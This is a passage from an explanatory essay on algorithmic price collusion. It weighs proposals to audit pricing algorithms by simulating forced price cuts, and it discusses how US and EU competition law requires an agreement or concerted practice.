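Harrington proposed making certain pricing rules unlawful whether or not the firms had communicated. Courts look for messages between competitors because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, but an authority can inspect an algorithm's. Researchers would first have to identify properties that are common in collusive policies and rare in competitive ones, and then check that banning them would lower prices without preventing efficient pricing.

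A forced price cut is a natural test for a law that bans punishing responses, but such a law could cover too much. It could prohibit price matching, and even the behaviour of a firm that only maximises its current profit, since that firm also lowers its price when a rival does. A ban on responding to rivals at all would be simpler to enforce, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider it far too limiting because algorithms have to react to market conditions.

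A ban on threats could also cover too little. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present their threat-free equilibrium as evidence that preventing threats would not prevent high prices. They discuss an alternative to the ban, developed by Hartline, Long and Zhang and by Chassang and Ortner, that uses a measure called swap regret. An algorithm has low swap regret if it could not have earned much more by replacing every instance of one price with another. The average price becomes competitive if both firms' algorithms meet this standard in the long run, but the threat-free equilibrium can still arise if only one does.

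It may also be unclear which firm has broken the rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that high prices are a property of the pair of policies, so authorities should monitor prices and disrupt harmful pairings instead of looking for threats. Even if they are right about most pairs, an authority could still prohibit an individual policy that punished undercutting by many different rivals.

An authority would also need access to the policies. Eschenbaum and Meylahn point out that broader access improves detection but works against firms' interest in keeping their algorithms and data confidential. A law could limit the loss of confidentiality by requiring firms to run the tests themselves before deployment and keep the results.

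### The requirement of an agreement

Under current law, a pricing policy that punishes price cuts is not enough to establish a cartel. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies. Plaintiffs can use circumstantial evidence to prove these, so Arunachaleswaran and colleagues go too far when they write that courts have required overt communication. The circumstantial evidence must suggest an agreement rather than just firms responding to each other independently. A forced-cut test has difficulty meeting this standard, because two algorithms can learn the same responses without any contact between the firms.

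Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of a full agreement. But the EU courts have long allowed firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, and a concerted practice requires some direct or indirect contact. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, firms remain responsible for prices set by their algorithms. A firm therefore can't blame its software for an illegal practice, but this responsibility doesn't turn a learned response into a concerted practice.

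*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, gives an economic reason for the emphasis on communication. Talking can help firms settle on a collusive strategy and make threats credible, whereas price signals alone are unlikely to be enough when the firms disagree about what the arrangement should be. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that committing to an algorithm might itself count as communicating the threat it contains. This would be easier to argue if the competitor could read the algorithm than if it had to infer the threat from prices.

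The tests could still support a case that has other evidence of an agreement. If messages showed that two firms had agreed to use a common pricing rule, a forced cut could show how the rule enforced the agreed price. The tests could also be relevant under laws that do not require an agreement. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, but in the *Ethyl* case of 1984 a federal appeals court required at least some sign of oppressiveness where there is no agreement, such as anticompetitive intent or the lack of an independent business reason. A forced cut could help rule out a claimed business reason. In EU merger control, under the *Airtours* judgment of 2002, a finding that a merger would lead to tacit coordination requires, among other conditions, a credible way to deter departures from the common policy. A simulated price war could be directly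 relevant to that condition.

Prominent US cases about pricing software have relied on other evidence. In 2015, an online poster seller pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to fix prices and coordinate their pricing algorithms. The Justice Department's 2024 complaint against RealPage alleged that competing landlords had shared confidential data through the company's rental-pricing software. Neither case required proof that an algorithm would punish a price cut.

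Research from 2026 still describes these audits as proposals and cites no case in which a court or competition authority relied on one. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call theirs a promising basis for auditing under limited information, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expect evidence of this kind to reach regulators and courts more and more often. An authority may have used such a test in a confidential investigation, but no court appears to have ruled publicly on whether a forced price cut in simulation can help prove collusion.
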